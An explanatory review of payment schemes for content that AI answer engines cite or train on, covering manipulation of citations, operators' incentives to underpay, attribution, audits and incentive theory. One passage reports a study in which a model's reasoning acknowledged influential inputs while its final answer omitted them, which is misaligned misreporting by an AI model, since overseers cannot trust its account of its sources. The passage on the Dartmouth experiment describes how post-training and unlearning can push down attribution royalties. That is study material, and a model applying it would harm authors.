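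A stable rule doesn't necessarily produce good answers. The winner-takes-all rule usually gave users the most relevant answers and citations, but it left publishers worst off because they spent so much on edits. The softmax rule left publishers best off. Dekel and colleagues conclude that an operator should choose a rule according to how much it cares about users and publishers.

Credit in the model always adds up to one, so publishers as a group can only lose by editing, just as they would with a fixed pool. The model also doesn't track accuracy. A page can get closer to the answer by correcting a mistake or by repeating one, and its publisher earns the same either way. The results can be used to compare how strongly different rules encourage publishers to edit, but not to judge whether the edits are improvements.

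### Repeated play against a defence

Xu and colleagues do separate quality from manipulation, and add an operator that fights back. In each round of their game, a supplier looks at the operator's current defence and rewrites its pages to win more citations. The operator compares the pages before and after, tries to infer the supplier's methods, and updates its defence. Each page has a quality *q* and a degree of manipulation *m*, and its chance of citation rises with

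β × *q* − α × *m* + noise

where α is the strength of the defence. The supplier wants citations, less the cost of rewriting. The operator wants to suppress citations won by manipulation without penalising good pages by mistake.

That last goal causes the trouble. Good pages often have the same headings, figures and confident tone that manipulators add, so *q* and *m* can be correlated. Xu and colleagues derive the operator's best defence, for small changes around the current state, as

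α* = max{ 0, (*B* − *K* × ρ) ÷ *D* }

Here ρ is the correlation between quality and manipulation, *B* measures how many of the supplier's citations a slight penalty removes, *K* is the harm from penalising good pages, and *D* stops the defence from growing without limit. If *B* is 0.3 and *K* is 0.5, the best defence weakens as ρ rises and reaches zero when ρ is 0.6. Above 0.6, the operator does better by not defending against manipulation.

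They also simulated five rounds on shopping questions. The supplier used an automatic GEO tool, and the operator warned its model about suspicious pages. Unsupported claims accumulated in the rewritten pages, and both the pages and the answers ended up worse than they would have been without rewriting.

Their remedy rewards suppliers for highlighting checkable facts. The operator still calculates a suspicion score for each rewritten page, but subtracts a credit for each such fact that the rewrite makes more prominent and the original page supports. In their example, a rewritten page for earbuds earns credit for emphasizing the battery life, sweat resistance and weight, but not for the phrase "industry-leading". The operator then shows its model the pages with the lowest scores first and removes none.

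Xu and colleagues compared this method with three ordinary defences on three sets of questions and three small commercial models. Their main measure, Net, is the fraction of the supplier's gain that the defence removes plus the change in the supplier's visibility relative to no rewriting. The new method beat the best alternative by 12.1 percentage points on average. Removing suspicious pages outright usually reduced suppliers' visibility about as much as it protected users, so its Net was near zero.

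Net is an odd yardstick, however. If *g*₀ is the supplier's visibility before rewriting, *g*ₐ its visibility after rewriting with no defence, and *g*_d its visibility with the defence, the definition simplifies to

Net = *g*_d × (1 ÷ *g*₀ − 1 ÷ *g*ₐ)

This is above zero only when rewriting would have raised visibility without a defence. A defence that persuaded suppliers to stop rewriting would score zero. On shopping questions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the published figures imply that, without a defence, the rewrites produced under the new method would have raised visibility by about 19%, and those produced under the warning by 1%. Much of the difference in Net therefore comes from what suppliers wrote.

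Direct ratings of quality are more informative, and they show smaller gains. A language model rated the rewritten pages on a scale from 0 to 1, and they averaged 0.76 under the new method and 0.72 to 0.74 under the others. The answers scored 0.52 under the new method and 0.51 or 0.52 under the others. The new method's rewrites seem to have been more substantial, but users would have noticed little difference in the answers.

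The credit works only with the penalty. When Xu and colleagues dropped the suspicion score and kept the credit, suppliers exploited the credit and Net turned negative. When the supplier was told the full rule and could optimise against it, the method still did far better than the warning alone. When they checked claims against an outside page that the supplier could write itself, a substantial share of the unsupported claims escaped detection, so they check each rewrite only against the page's own earlier version.

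This choice keeps the supplier from planting evidence during a rewrite, but it limits what the scheme can reward. A new page earns no credit because it has no earlier version. A false claim on the original page counts as supported, so a producer could publish the invented weed-killer figure first and make it prominent later. If the gardener behind page B repeats the trial next spring and adds the results, the new work earns nothing and may even look suspicious, because the old page doesn't support it.

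## The AI company's own incentives

The operator that defends its answers against manipulative pages also pays the producers. It decides what the engine retrieves and cites, keeps the records, usually picks the payment formula, and keeps whatever it doesn't pay out. Auction and payment theorists traditionally assume that whoever runs a scheme will follow its rules. *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions* (2025) drops that assumption for online marketplaces and requires incentive compatibility for the platform as well as for buyers and sellers. Whether an answer engine's payment scheme is incentive-compatible for its operator depends on the contract with producers. The operator can pay a price per use, as Ceramic does, a fixed share of revenue, as Perplexity does with Comet Plus, or whatever it judges a contribution to be worth, as Google does in its pilot.

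### A price per use or a share of revenue

In Example 1, subscribers pay $5,000 a month and answers contain 40,000 citations, three per answer. Producers get $4,000 a month whether the operator pays them 10 cents per citation or 80% of its revenue. The two contracts differ once the operator changes its behaviour.

| What the operator does | Producers get, at 10¢ per citation | Producers get, at 80% of revenue |
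|---|---|---|
| Cites three paid sources per answer | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Cites two paid sources per answer | $2,667 | $4,000 |
| Replaces a quarter of paid sources with free ones | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Leaves a tenth of citations out of its records | $3,600 | $4,000 |

An operator that pays per citation keeps $2,333 instead of $1,000 if it cites two sources rather than three. Even if the change drove away half its subscribers, it would keep $1,167, still more than before. Under the revenue share, it keeps $1 per subscriber however many sources it cites, so it loses $1 for each subscriber the change drives away.

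Only the last row involves a false record. Operators routinely change the other quantities for ordinary reasons. Strauss and colleagues found that, in search mode, Gemini answered 34% of questions without any recorded search and GPT-4o 24%. These figures date from spring 2025, and some searches may be missing from the logs. An operator could cut its bill with the model and search settings it already adjusts, though these figures are not evidence that anyone was avoiding payments.

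A price per use does give the operator a strong reason to stop fraud. If a producer's fake account triggers 2,000 citations, the operator collects a $5 fee and pays out $200. Under the revenue share, the operator keeps $1 of the fee and the other producers bear the loss, so the operator would be slightly better off leaving the account alone.

### Steering towards cheaper sources

Music companies have faced the problem in the table's third row. In 2014 the online radio company Pandora agreed to play recordings from Merlin, a coalition of independent labels, more often in return for lower royalties. Bourreau and Gaudin (2018), in *Streaming Platform and Strategic Recommendation Bias*, use the case to motivate a model in which a platform charges a flat fee, pays royalties per play, and recommends a mix of content to each subscriber. They show that the platform recommends more of the cheaper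 content than subscribers would like, and that the bias grows with the gap in royalties. The bias is limited because the platform has to lower its subscription price to keep people who dislike the mix.

A simplified version of their calculation, applied to Example 1, illustrates this. Let *b* be the fraction of a subscriber's sources that the operator moves from paid to free pages. The operator saves $4 × *b* in royalties. Suppose it has to cut the fee by $8 × *b*² to keep the subscriber. The gain, 4*b* − 8*b*², is largest when *b* is a quarter, where the operator saves $1 per subscriber and cuts the fee by 50 cents. Under these numbers, the operator moves a quarter of the citations even though nobody would accept an engine with only free sources, even if it cost nothing.

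Readers of AI answers would probably need less compensation than music listeners for being steered to cheaper sources. Pandora's experiments with steering barely changed how long people listened, and a person who asks about weeds is even less likely to notice that the engine has switched gardening sites. Bourreau and Gaudin also show that the ability to steer can push royalties down, because content owners know the platform will use their content less if they charge more. An AI engine may therefore seldom use the pages of a publisher that negotiates a high price per use.

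### What a fixed share leaves open

The revenue share removes the gain from undercounting only if producers can check that the operator paid out the whole pool. If the operator tells every producer that the month's total was 50,000 citations when the true total was 40,000, each citation earns 8 cents, a site with 1,000 citations gets $80 instead of $100, and the operator keeps an extra $800. No producer can detect this from its own statement, because other sites might really have received more citations.

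*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies cheating of this kind. It calls a deviation from the rules safe if everything each participant sees has an innocent explanation, and a set of rules credible if the person running it prefers following the rules to every safe deviation. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the winner bid $100 and the second-highest bid was $60, the auctioneer can still charge $99, because the winner can't rule out that somebody bid $99. The paper quotes a trade report that sellers of ad space in online auctions raised minimum prices after seeing the bids. According to the report, the practice persisted because publishers and advertisers would have had to compare their data to catch it.

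Producers could catch the false total in the same way, by adding up everyone's payments, but confidentiality makes this difficult. Digital Content Next's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026) counts about 35 publishers with OpenAI agreements and about 20 in Perplexity's programme, and notes that much licensing activity remains confidential. The operator can also shrink the pool before anyone divides it. If it sells the answer engine in a $20 bundle with storage and other software, it decides how much of the $20 counts as revenue from answers. Counting $3 instead of $5 cuts the pool by 40%.

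Even when the operator pays out every dollar, it can favour some sources for its own gain. If it moves 4,000 of the 40,000 citations to a site it owns, it gets $400 back. It can also profit without owning a site, by selling promotion. Spotify's Discovery Mode gives music extra promotion in return for a lower royalty. Gambato and Sandrini (2024) analyse this arrangement as a bias built into recommendations in *"Dance to my Tune!" Discovery Mode and Built-In Recommendation Bias*. Suppose a site with 1,000 citations offers to hand back 30% of its pay if the engine doubles its citations. The site's income rises from $100 to $140, the operator gets $60, and the other producers lose $100 between them. An operator could also punish a publisher that had sued it by cutting the publisher's share of the pool, and the money would go to the publisher's competitors.

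### Payment by the operator's own judgement

Economists have studied the third contract in workplaces, where managers award bonuses for performance that no court could verify. A manager can save money by understating that performance. *Relational Contracts With and Between Agents* (Baldenius and Glover, 2010) compares two remedies for this problem, reputation and bonus pools.

Reputation keeps the payer honest if cheating costs it more in future than it saves today. In their model, the payer keeps a promise only if the one-off saving from breaking it is no larger than the resulting loss per period divided by the discount rate. An operator that discounts the future at 1% a month and would lose $20 a month in useful content has $2,000 at stake, so understating a contribution by $1,000 isn't worth it. But the workers in the model notice when the manager cheats because they know how hard they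 worked, whereas producers don't know how much their pages contributed to answers they never saw. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* that participants in Google's pilot have trouble following even their own earnings from month to month. Participants can leave at any time, according to Davies and Guaglione, but Google loses almost nothing when one small site does.

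With a bonus pool, the payer commits to a total in advance and uses its judgement only to divide it. When pay depends on a subjective evaluation, some of the money has to be able to go to a third party, so that the payer doesn't profit from a bad review. Lang (2023) traces this principle to work from the 1980s. In a pool, the other producers act as the third party. Baldenius and Glover warn that workers who deal with one another repeatedly can agree to slack off together, since the pool pays out anyway. That seems unlikely among thousands of anonymous websites but more plausible among a few large publishers.

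Google could therefore announce the total payout at the start of each month, which would let it keep its test of whether a page contributed "significantly" but remove much of its incentive to apply that test harshly. It could still favour some producers over others.

### An experiment at Dartmouth College

The remedies so far assume that an honest measurement would solve the problem. A workshop paper by Keating and colleagues at Dartmouth College describes how the payer can pay less even when the measurement is honest. In their setting, an AI company trains a model on books, some free to use and some by authors it has to pay. Whenever the model writes something, an independent attributor estimates which training passages influenced the text and pays their owners.

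The setup is designed to make cheating difficult. The attributor has authentic copies of the books and the exact model that wrote the text, and it chooses its own method. The company can't edit the data, substitute another model, or see any scores. It controls only post-training, the further training that developers routinely do before releasing a model.

The weak point is how the attributor measures influence. Methods such as TRAK and LoGra, the two in the experiment, compare gradients. A gradient describes how the model's parameters would need to change to predict a given piece of text better. A passage gets a high score if training on it would change the parameters in much the same direction as training on the model's output. But a passage the model already predicts well has only a small gradient. If the model gives the correct next character a probability of 50%, the gradient for that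 character's score in the model's last layer has a size of 0.5, and at 95% it is 0.05. Further training on an author's book can therefore lower the book's measured influence even as the model learns it better.

The company can also do the reverse to the free books through unlearning, which means training the model to be worse at predicting their text. This makes the text's gradients larger and raises its scores.

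Keating and colleagues tested both steps on NanoGPT, a small language model with about 11 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, including *Moby-Dick*, *Dracula* and *Middlemarch*. They treated five books as free and 15 as paid, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions. The model continued 200 excerpts, ten from each book. At five points in each continuation, the attributor ranked all training passages and split the payment equally among the top 1,000. Since 15 of the 20 books were paid, an accurate method should give their authors about 75 cents of each dollar. The attributor initially gave them 72 cents.

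| Model | Correct next characters in the authors' unseen text | Continuations matched to the right book | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.1% | 67.4% | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| More training on the authors' books | 60.5% | 82.4% | $0.65 (−9.1%) | $0.67 (−6.9%) |
| The same, with mild unlearning of the free books | 58.0% | 79.2% | $0.47 (−35.8%) | $0.61 (−15.3%) |
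| The same, with stronger unlearning | 48.4% | 82.1% | $0.26 (−62.5%) | $0.60 (−16.7%) |

With stronger unlearning, the worst-hit author lost 88.6% under TRAK and 43.4% under LoGra. In a separate demonstration, Keating and colleagues trained a model only on *Romeo and Juliet* and the first *Star Wars* screenplay, then applied the method to the screenplay. The model still produced text about Luke and the Death Star, but under TRAK the share paid to George Lucas fell from 45% to 10%.

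Keating and colleagues argue that the company gets more value from the authors while paying them less. Their evidence for the added value is how often GPT-4o could tell which book a continuation sounded like (third column). But in the strongest version, the company's model became almost 20 percentage points less accurate on unseen text by the same authors, and Keating and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted, or learned particular passages too closely. A model that repeats phrases from *Dracula* is easy to recognise without being more useful. The fairer reading is that the company could cut the authors' pay sharply and still produce text in their style, but with a worse model.

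No company would give up that much accuracy to save on royalties. But the first step alone cut payments by 7–9%, and a developer might take it for unrelated reasons. Moving from mild to stronger unlearning cut the authors' remaining share by about 45% when attribution was measured with TRAK, but hardly changed it with LoGra. Paying only the top 1,000 passages may have made the attack easier, since a limited number of royalty-free passages with large gradients could push the authors' passages out.

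Commercial models are thousands of times larger, and Keating and colleagues are preparing tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They don't claim that every payment scheme based on attribution fails. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, had already shown that a developer can distort attribution scores for a much simpler kind of model. Unlike the Dartmouth attack, theirs assumed that the developer knew how the scores worked.

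### What carries over to retrieved pages

The gradient effect doesn't carry over to retrieved pages, because an attributor can judge a page by comparing its text with the answer. MaxShapley does this without access to the model's parameters, so further training can't hide that a page explains mowing height.

Training again affects payments if the operator pays sources only for what they add to the model's own knowledge. Suppose the lawn answer in Example 2 scores 0.85 with its sources and 0.15 without any, so the sources share credit for 0.70. The operator then trains the model on gardening pages, including these three, and its unaided answer improves to 0.60. The sources now share 0.25. At a fixed price per point of credit, their payment falls by 64%, although the engine retrieves the same pages and the user reads an equally good answer. As in the Dartmouth experiment, a producer's work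 becomes cheaper when the model learns it better. A fixed pool would protect the total payment, but money would move from pages the model had learned to pages it had not.

The free books have a counterpart as well. Suppose the operator adds a free page F, perhaps a government leaflet or a page of its own, that supports point 1 at 0.9 and point 2 at 0.8. The answer is no better, but the Shapley values change:

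| | A | B | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without F | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.400 | – |
| With F | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.375 |

If the operator keeps F's share, it gets back 13 of the 30 cents for this answer, even though every score is correct. Dividing the money only among paid sources would prevent this, but the contract has to require it. Otherwise the operator has a reason to collect free duplicates of everything it pays for, just as a dishonest producer has a reason to copy its own pages.

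### Letting outsiders check

An independent attributor can score sources without the operator's help, but it still needs a truthful list of them. Strauss and colleagues propose that operators attach an identifier and a relevance score to each retrieved page and pass both through to the final answer. The identifier could be a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the page's address or contents, which lets a publisher confirm a match without exposing the text. Anyone with the record could see which pages the model received and which it cited, and look for highly relevant pages it left uncredited. Existing open-source software can record all this. Strauss and colleagues think operators may hold back for fear of liability, but that customers in law, medicine and finance might pay extra for the evidence.

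Such records are useful only if they are complete. In the same study, 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages that were missing from its search logs, and OpenAI's consumer product seemed to visit far more websites than were listed in the logs available to developers. A publisher can check an operator's records against its own server logs, but only for live fetches, not stored copies. Full logs would also expose what users asked, so most producers would probably have to accept totals, while an auditor could see the details.

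Asking the model which sources it used is not enough, because the answer depends on how the operator trained it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trained a model to report which suggestions in its input had influenced its answer. When the training did not cover the model's closing statement, its written reasoning acknowledged the influential suggestions in 77% of 52 cases, but the closing statement credited them in none. Training on the closing statement worked much better. An operator could therefore have a model that acknowledges its sources in its reasoning but leaves them out of the answer because nobody trained it to include them.

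Cryptography can prevent some later tampering. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) has bidders submit sealed commitments, which the auctioneer forwards to everyone before anyone reveals a bid. An operator could similarly publish a fingerprint of each day's log, which would stop it from rewriting the log after learning which days an auditor had picked. It could still omit citations or add false ones for a favoured site when it first records the log. The auction design has the same problem, because the auctioneer can commit to many fake bids and reveal only the useful ones.

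Audit rights have to cover these cases, and penalties have to be higher when audits are less frequent. If an auditor checks one month in twelve and the operator can keep $800 a month by inflating the total, the penalty has to exceed $9,600 for each false month the auditor finds. The auditor has to be independent of both sides. Microsoft runs a content marketplace and has used content from it in Copilot, so it is on both sides of the sale. *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions* calls for rules that still work when the platform colludes with the seller or some of the buyers.

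Producers can also withhold their work. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (2025) models creators who choose how much to produce and how much of it to share with a platform's AI, and a platform that sets its revenue-sharing rule with those choices in mind. The threat to withhold work is most effective for publishers whose work has no free substitute.

### The case for secrecy

Operators can answer, with good support, that a published formula shows spammers exactly what to do. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how American law schools responded to a magazine ranking with published weights. Some cut full-time enrolment to raise their median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. When online retailers manipulated Google's search results and asked for more openness about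 ranking, Google became more secretive.

Ederer and colleagues model a worker who does two tasks and knows better than the employer which one is easier. If the pay rates are public, the worker concentrates on the easy task. They propose that the employer write two pay schedules, each favouring a different task, and commit to choosing between them at random after the work is done. Suppose an answer engine has one schedule that pays $8 per point for clear, quotable text and $2 per point for original facts, and another that reverses the rates. A producer with 100 points to earn gets either $800 or $200 if it puts all its effort into quotable text, and a certain $500 if it splits its effort evenly.

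The average is $500 either way, so the scheme works only on producers who dislike risk, such as a local newspaper. A spam operation with thousands of pages on many subjects, paid by several answer engines, can absorb the bad months and concentrate on whatever is cheapest to fake. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent contract does better when the worker is not risk-averse enough. Uncertainty about the formula would thus burden honest small publishers most and do least to stop the spam operations it is aimed at. Spam operations can also work out much of a secret formula by trial and error.

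Secrecy also gives the operator more safe ways to cheat, in Akbarpour and Li's terms, because every hidden weight, threshold or total is another possible innocent explanation for a low payment. The random draw avoids this problem because the operator can publish both schedules, commit to the draw in advance with a cryptographic fingerprint, and reveal it at the end of the month.

The operator's argument also applies to only part of what it keeps hidden. Publishing its spam filters or retrieval ranking signals would help cheats, but they would gain very little from knowing the qualifying revenue, the size of the pool, the total number of paid uses and the rule for dividing the money. Producers need those four items to check their payments. Amazon announces the size of its Kindle fund and pays by the page under a public rule, while keeping its fraud monitoring private. Google's pilot gives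 producers a monthly sum without any of the figures behind it.

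## Paying for costly original work

Even if an operator stops every fake query and keeps honest records, a newspaper that spends three months on an investigation could still lose money on it, because the payment rule determines how much of the investigation's value the newspaper receives. Economists worked on this problem long before answer engines existed, starting with teams of workers.

### Dividing the whole value

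Suppose two producers' pages together supply an engine's answers on a subject. The producers put in efforts *e*₁ and *e*₂, the answers are worth *e*₁ + *e*₂, and an effort of *e* costs its producer *e*² ÷ 2. The marginal value of effort is 1 and its marginal cost is *e*, so each producer's efficient effort is 1. The answers are then worth 2 and the costs total 1, which leaves a surplus of 1.

Now suppose the operator sees only the total value and splits it equally. Each producer keeps half of what its effort adds, so it chooses an effort of ½. The answers are worth 1, the costs come to 0.25, and the surplus falls to 0.75. An unequal split does worse, and a 70/30 split gives a surplus of 0.71. The loss also grows with the number of producers. If 22 outlets share equally, each puts in 1/22 of the efficient effort, and the surplus is 0.98 out of a possible 11.

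Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that no way of dividing the whole value among producers gets them all to work efficiently. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, filled in the gaps in the proof. Suppose the value drops by a small amount ε because one producer slacked. The operator can't tell which one, so each producer's pay has to fall by at least what that producer would have saved by slacking. At the efficient point, that saving is about ε. With *n* producers, total pay therefore has to fall by about *n* × ε, but if the whole value is divided, it falls by only ε.

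An operator with attribution scores knows more than the total. If it could measure *e*₁ and *e*₂ separately, it could pay each producer the value of its own contribution, as the Shapley value would here, and both would choose an effort of 1. The difficulty returns when sources depend on one another. The question about Corliss Archer needs two pages, so even with accurate scores, each page earns half of the answer's value and half the return on any improvement.

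When sources overlap, Shapley payment can reward too much effort. In Example 2, B's owner earns more for stronger support on point 1 even though the answer is no better. But if A's support rises from 0.9 to 1.0, A's owner earns another 0.05, exactly what the answer gains.

### Who could absorb the difference

The operator can solve this problem by making the payments add up to less than the value. In Border's version, it promises each producer a fixed sum if the total reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. With two producers, it could pay each 0.9 if the answers are worth 2. A producer who expects the other to work nets 0.4 by working too, and nothing by slacking. Somebody outside the team has to keep the remaining 0.2, which Holmstrom saw as a reason firms with partly separate owners have an advantage over partnerships.

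The operator is the obvious outsider, but it also measures the value, so it has a reason to under-report. If it reports 2, it keeps 0.2, and if it reports 1.99, it keeps everything. The producers could also get stuck doing nothing, because one working alone would need an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn 0.9. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work when team members dislike risk, and a local newspaper can hardly let its monthly income depend on how hard strangers work.

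Of the contracts in use, a fixed share of revenue is closest to Holmstrom's model of a team, because the producers divide whatever the share brings in. Under a price per use, the operator absorbs any difference between revenue and payments, and it could set the price at the value of one more unit of good work. But paying per use also gives the operator a reason to cite fewer paid sources.

### Contests for a fixed pool

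If the size of the pool doesn't depend on the producers' work, they compete only over how to divide it. Suppose the two producers share a pool *P* in proportion to effort, with the same costs as before. Each does best with an effort of √*P* ÷ 2, or 0.71 if the pool is 2. This effort doesn't depend on the work's value to readers, so it would still be 0.71 if the pages were useless or if they were ten times as useful.

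The pool in Example 1 grows with subscriptions, but little of the growth reaches the site that caused it. Suppose a site with 1,000 of the 40,000 citations publishes something good enough to bring in ten new subscribers, which adds $40 to the pool. If the newcomers ask about the same mix of subjects as everyone else, the site gets ten more citations and earns $1 of that $40. It could earn far more by taking citations from its rivals. If each outlet's share is proportional to its spending, 22 identical outlets competing for $4,000 spend about $3,818 in total.

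AI tools can make these contests less predictable. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) models creators whose work improves when others put in more effort, because an AI system lets them reuse each other's work. The platform sees the quality of each creator's work but not the effort behind it. Under both the pro-rata rule and winner-takes-all, some of these markets have no stable outcome, because whatever effort levels the creators choose, at least one of them would gain by changing their own.

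Their alternative sets a maximum share of the money for each creator in advance and pays that share multiplied by the quality of the work, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two creators are each assigned half of $4,000 and one delivers a quality of 0.6, that creator gets $1,200 and the operator keeps the other $800. A rival's improvement can therefore only help a creator. Ohayon and colleagues prove that a stable outcome always exists under this rule, and that one stable outcome is best for all the creators and has the highest total quality. As in Holmstrom's solution, the operator gains by marking quality down, because it keeps what it withholds.

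Ohayon and colleagues prove that finding the best maximum shares, or even getting reasonably close, is computationally intractable in general. They also give a fast method that works almost perfectly in large random markets. It ranks creators by cost and supports as many of the cheapest as the budget allows. It works because their random markets draw cost and quality independently. In journalism the expensive work is often the valuable work, so an operator that used this method would fund cheaper work and leave out investigations.

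### Effort goes where the score is cheapest

Higher payments may increase effort without producing more reporting. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multi-Task Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Paying for measured results draws effort away from work that isn't measured, and the employer may do better with a flat wage.

A producer can raise its score by reporting or by gaming. Suppose an effort of *r* on reporting costs *r*² ÷ 2, an effort of *g* on gaming costs *k* × *g*² ÷ 2, and each adds one point per unit. Readers benefit only from the reporting, at 1 per unit. If the operator pays *w* per point, the producer chooses *r* = *w* and *g* = *w* ÷ *k*. Doubling the pay doubles both, so the mix stays the same. The operator's best rate depends on how cheap gaming is:

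| Cost of gaming (*k*) | Best pay per point | Surplus at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming is impossible | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 1 (as costly as reporting) | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.045 |

Language models have made rewriting much cheaper but have done less to reduce the cost of visiting court archives. By this reasoning, an operator should pay less per point as AI improves. Paying by score can still work if adding a missing fact is the cheapest way to gain points, because sources will then add facts.

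*Performance Manipulation* (2026) uses the same argument to reach nearly the opposite recommendation. In its model of a contest, mechanical effort becomes easier and threatens to crowd out creative effort, and the organiser should respond with larger prizes concentrated at the top. Steeper prizes reduce the number of contestants who manipulate the measure and never lower anyone's average performance, though how to balance them against a limited budget remains an open question. The recommendation makes sense where contestants can't reach the top by manipulation alone, but on answer engines they sometimes can. CORE's rewrites, for example, won most product rankings without adding anything useful. Steep prizes would also leave little for small sites.

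In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmstrom describes moving from narrow models of pay for performance to broader ones, in which employees have many tasks and firms rely heavily on tools other than money. An operator that deals with thousands of anonymous sites has few such tools.

### Popular subjects and rare ones

Producers also choose what to write about, and paying more for engagement can change that choice in ways that leave users worse off. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies payment rules with two natural features: better content earns at least as much as worse content, and the total paid out never falls when someone's content improves.

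Suppose ten producers serve 20 users. Eleven users want to know about lawns, and the other nine each want a different rare subject. Each user is worth $1, split equally among the producers who cover that user's subject. If all ten write about lawns, each earns $1.10. A producer who switched to a rare subject would earn $1, so nobody switches. If one good page is enough for any user, this arrangement serves 11 users, although the same ten producers could have served all 20.

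Yao and colleagues prove that every rule with those two features leads to this crowding in markets of this kind. When there are many producers, users get at most *K* ÷ (*K* + 1) of the possible benefit, where *K* is the number of results they look at. That limit is half if they look at one result and three-quarters if they look at three. The theorem covers MaxShapley's rule for a single key point, because the rule's total payout equals the best page's score, which can't fall when a page improves.

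Yao and colleagues propose letting the total payment fall once a subject is crowded, using leave-one-out scoring. If users need only one source, the best page is paid for how much better it is than the second best, and the others earn nothing. Two equally good lawn pages would both earn nothing, so their owners would have a reason to cover something else. They prove that when these payments are matched to users' attention, a producer who makes a change gains exactly what users gain from it, minus the producer's cost. There is then always a stable outcome with the highest possible welfare, although some markets may settle on a worse one.

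So the rule that divided credit poorly gives producers the right incentives when they choose a subject. It gives up budget balance to do this, as Holmstrom's theorem would suggest, and it is still easy to sabotage with a hostile copy. Yao and colleagues assume that the platform measures quality perfectly and that nobody posts copies.

### A single buyer of original work

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Market Design for AI* that stronger legal rights would not be enough to protect original work. In their model, many creators sell content to one company, which trains an AI on it. Each creator's content gives an imperfect picture of the truth. Effort makes the picture more precise, but a common trend or bias also affects it, to a degree that varies by creator. The company earns more as its AI becomes more precise. It knows how original each creator is, can pay for effort directly,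 and sets all the prices.

Producers make no effort if the company takes their content for free. Even when it has to pay, it pays too little because it is the only buyer. If the two producers in the earlier example do completely independent work, a price of 1 per unit would lead each to make the efficient effort of 1, but the company would pay 2 for content worth 2 and keep nothing. Its profit is highest at a price of ½, which leads each producer to make an effort of ½. The surplus is again 0.75, this time because of the buyer's market power.

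The shortfall is largest for the most original creators. The table compares the effort each kind of creator makes in this market with the efficient amount.

| Creator | Effort, as a share of the efficient amount |
|---|---|
| Fully original | 50% |
| Imitator | More than 50% |
| One of a very large number of identical imitators | 79% |

Dai and colleagues explain this with a news story that everybody reports. The first report is very valuable and the later ones add almost nothing, so even an ideal planner would ask little of the imitators, and the company would lose more by missing part of the first report than it could save by buying less. When many creators repeat one another, each cut in buying makes the remaining reports more valuable, which limits how far the company cuts, but an original creator has no comparable protection.

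The company pays original creators more per unit than imitators, but the difference is smaller than their work justifies. It can even overpay imitators. In one example with two creators, an ideal planner would have the more imitative one do nothing, but the company pays both because it buys too little from the other.

A second version of the model follows the market over time. As the company's AI improves, imitators rely on it more, and their work becomes more alike and less useful for training. In this version, the company can't tell imitators from original creators and pays everyone the same price. If that price attracts three imitators for every original creator, and the imitators' work has become worthless, the company will pay at most a quarter of what original work is worth. Original creators with better options leave. After that, more content from imitators can't raise the AI's precision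 above a certain limit.

Dai and colleagues call this the curse of precision. It depends on the single price, and they acknowledge that a company able to price by type would keep its original creators. They also assume the company cares only about immediate profit. Their model is about training data, but an engine that retrieves pages written with its own help could lose variety in a similar way.

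One proposal is for an intermediary to bargain for all creators together, much as collecting societies do for songwriters. It would pay each creator the full value of an extra unit of effort, plus or minus a fixed sum that divides the gains. The AI company would absorb any difference between the value of the content and the payments, the role Holmstrom gave to an outsider.

In the example with two producers, the fixed sum is a charge on the creators. If the company and the creators have equal bargaining power, the company gets 0.5 of the surplus of 1 and each creator gets 0.25. Each creator earns 1 for effort that costs 0.5, so each must pay back 0.25. Dai and colleagues reject a similar charge when the AI company sets it alone, partly because sellers don't expect to pay their buyers. Creators might trust their own organisation more, but a newspaper short of cash would find the fee just as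 hard to pay.

### Bonuses when creators can use AI

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, asks what a platform should do when it can't tell human work from AI output. In the model, users and creators have a range of tastes. A creator can either make content by hand at a fixed cost, matching their own taste, or generate it for free, in which case the AI's tendencies determine which taste it suits. Content earns more when it serves a taste with little supply relative to demand. Without intervention, AI output leads to too much content for some tastes and too little for others.

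The proposed scheme pays a flat bonus to any content whose own revenue reaches a threshold. AI rarely produces the kinds of content that are scarce, so the bonus goes mostly to content for tastes that the AI serves badly, and the platform never has to detect AI output. In a simulation with a poorly trained AI, a threshold of 0.110 and a bonus of 0.150 raised the platform's profit per user from 0.781 to 0.806. Lowering the threshold to 0.105 increased revenue, but the additional bonuses cost more than the revenue gained, so profit fell to 0.789.

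Chaimanowong then trained each generation of the AI on the content of the previous one. After ten generations without bonuses, most content had drifted to a middle ground that few users wanted. The platform's profit in the last period was 0.705 without bonuses and 0.801 with the lower threshold.

The platform has less reason to pay as the AI improves. In a second example, half of the users have tastes that the AI serves badly. When 10% or 15% of the AI's output went to that half, the platform gained by paying bonuses. At 20%, it did best by paying nothing and letting every creator use AI, even though the AI still served those users badly.

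In a setting like the simulations, the result that a threshold is about the best a platform can do requires the platform's cut to be at most two-thirds. The simulations use cuts of 85% and 90%, while Chaimanowong puts typical cuts at 30–45%. The model also gives every creator the same cost, so it does not account for an investigative reporter needing a larger bonus than a photographer. And a threshold encourages fake use, because a producer just below it needs only a little more revenue to collect the whole bonus.

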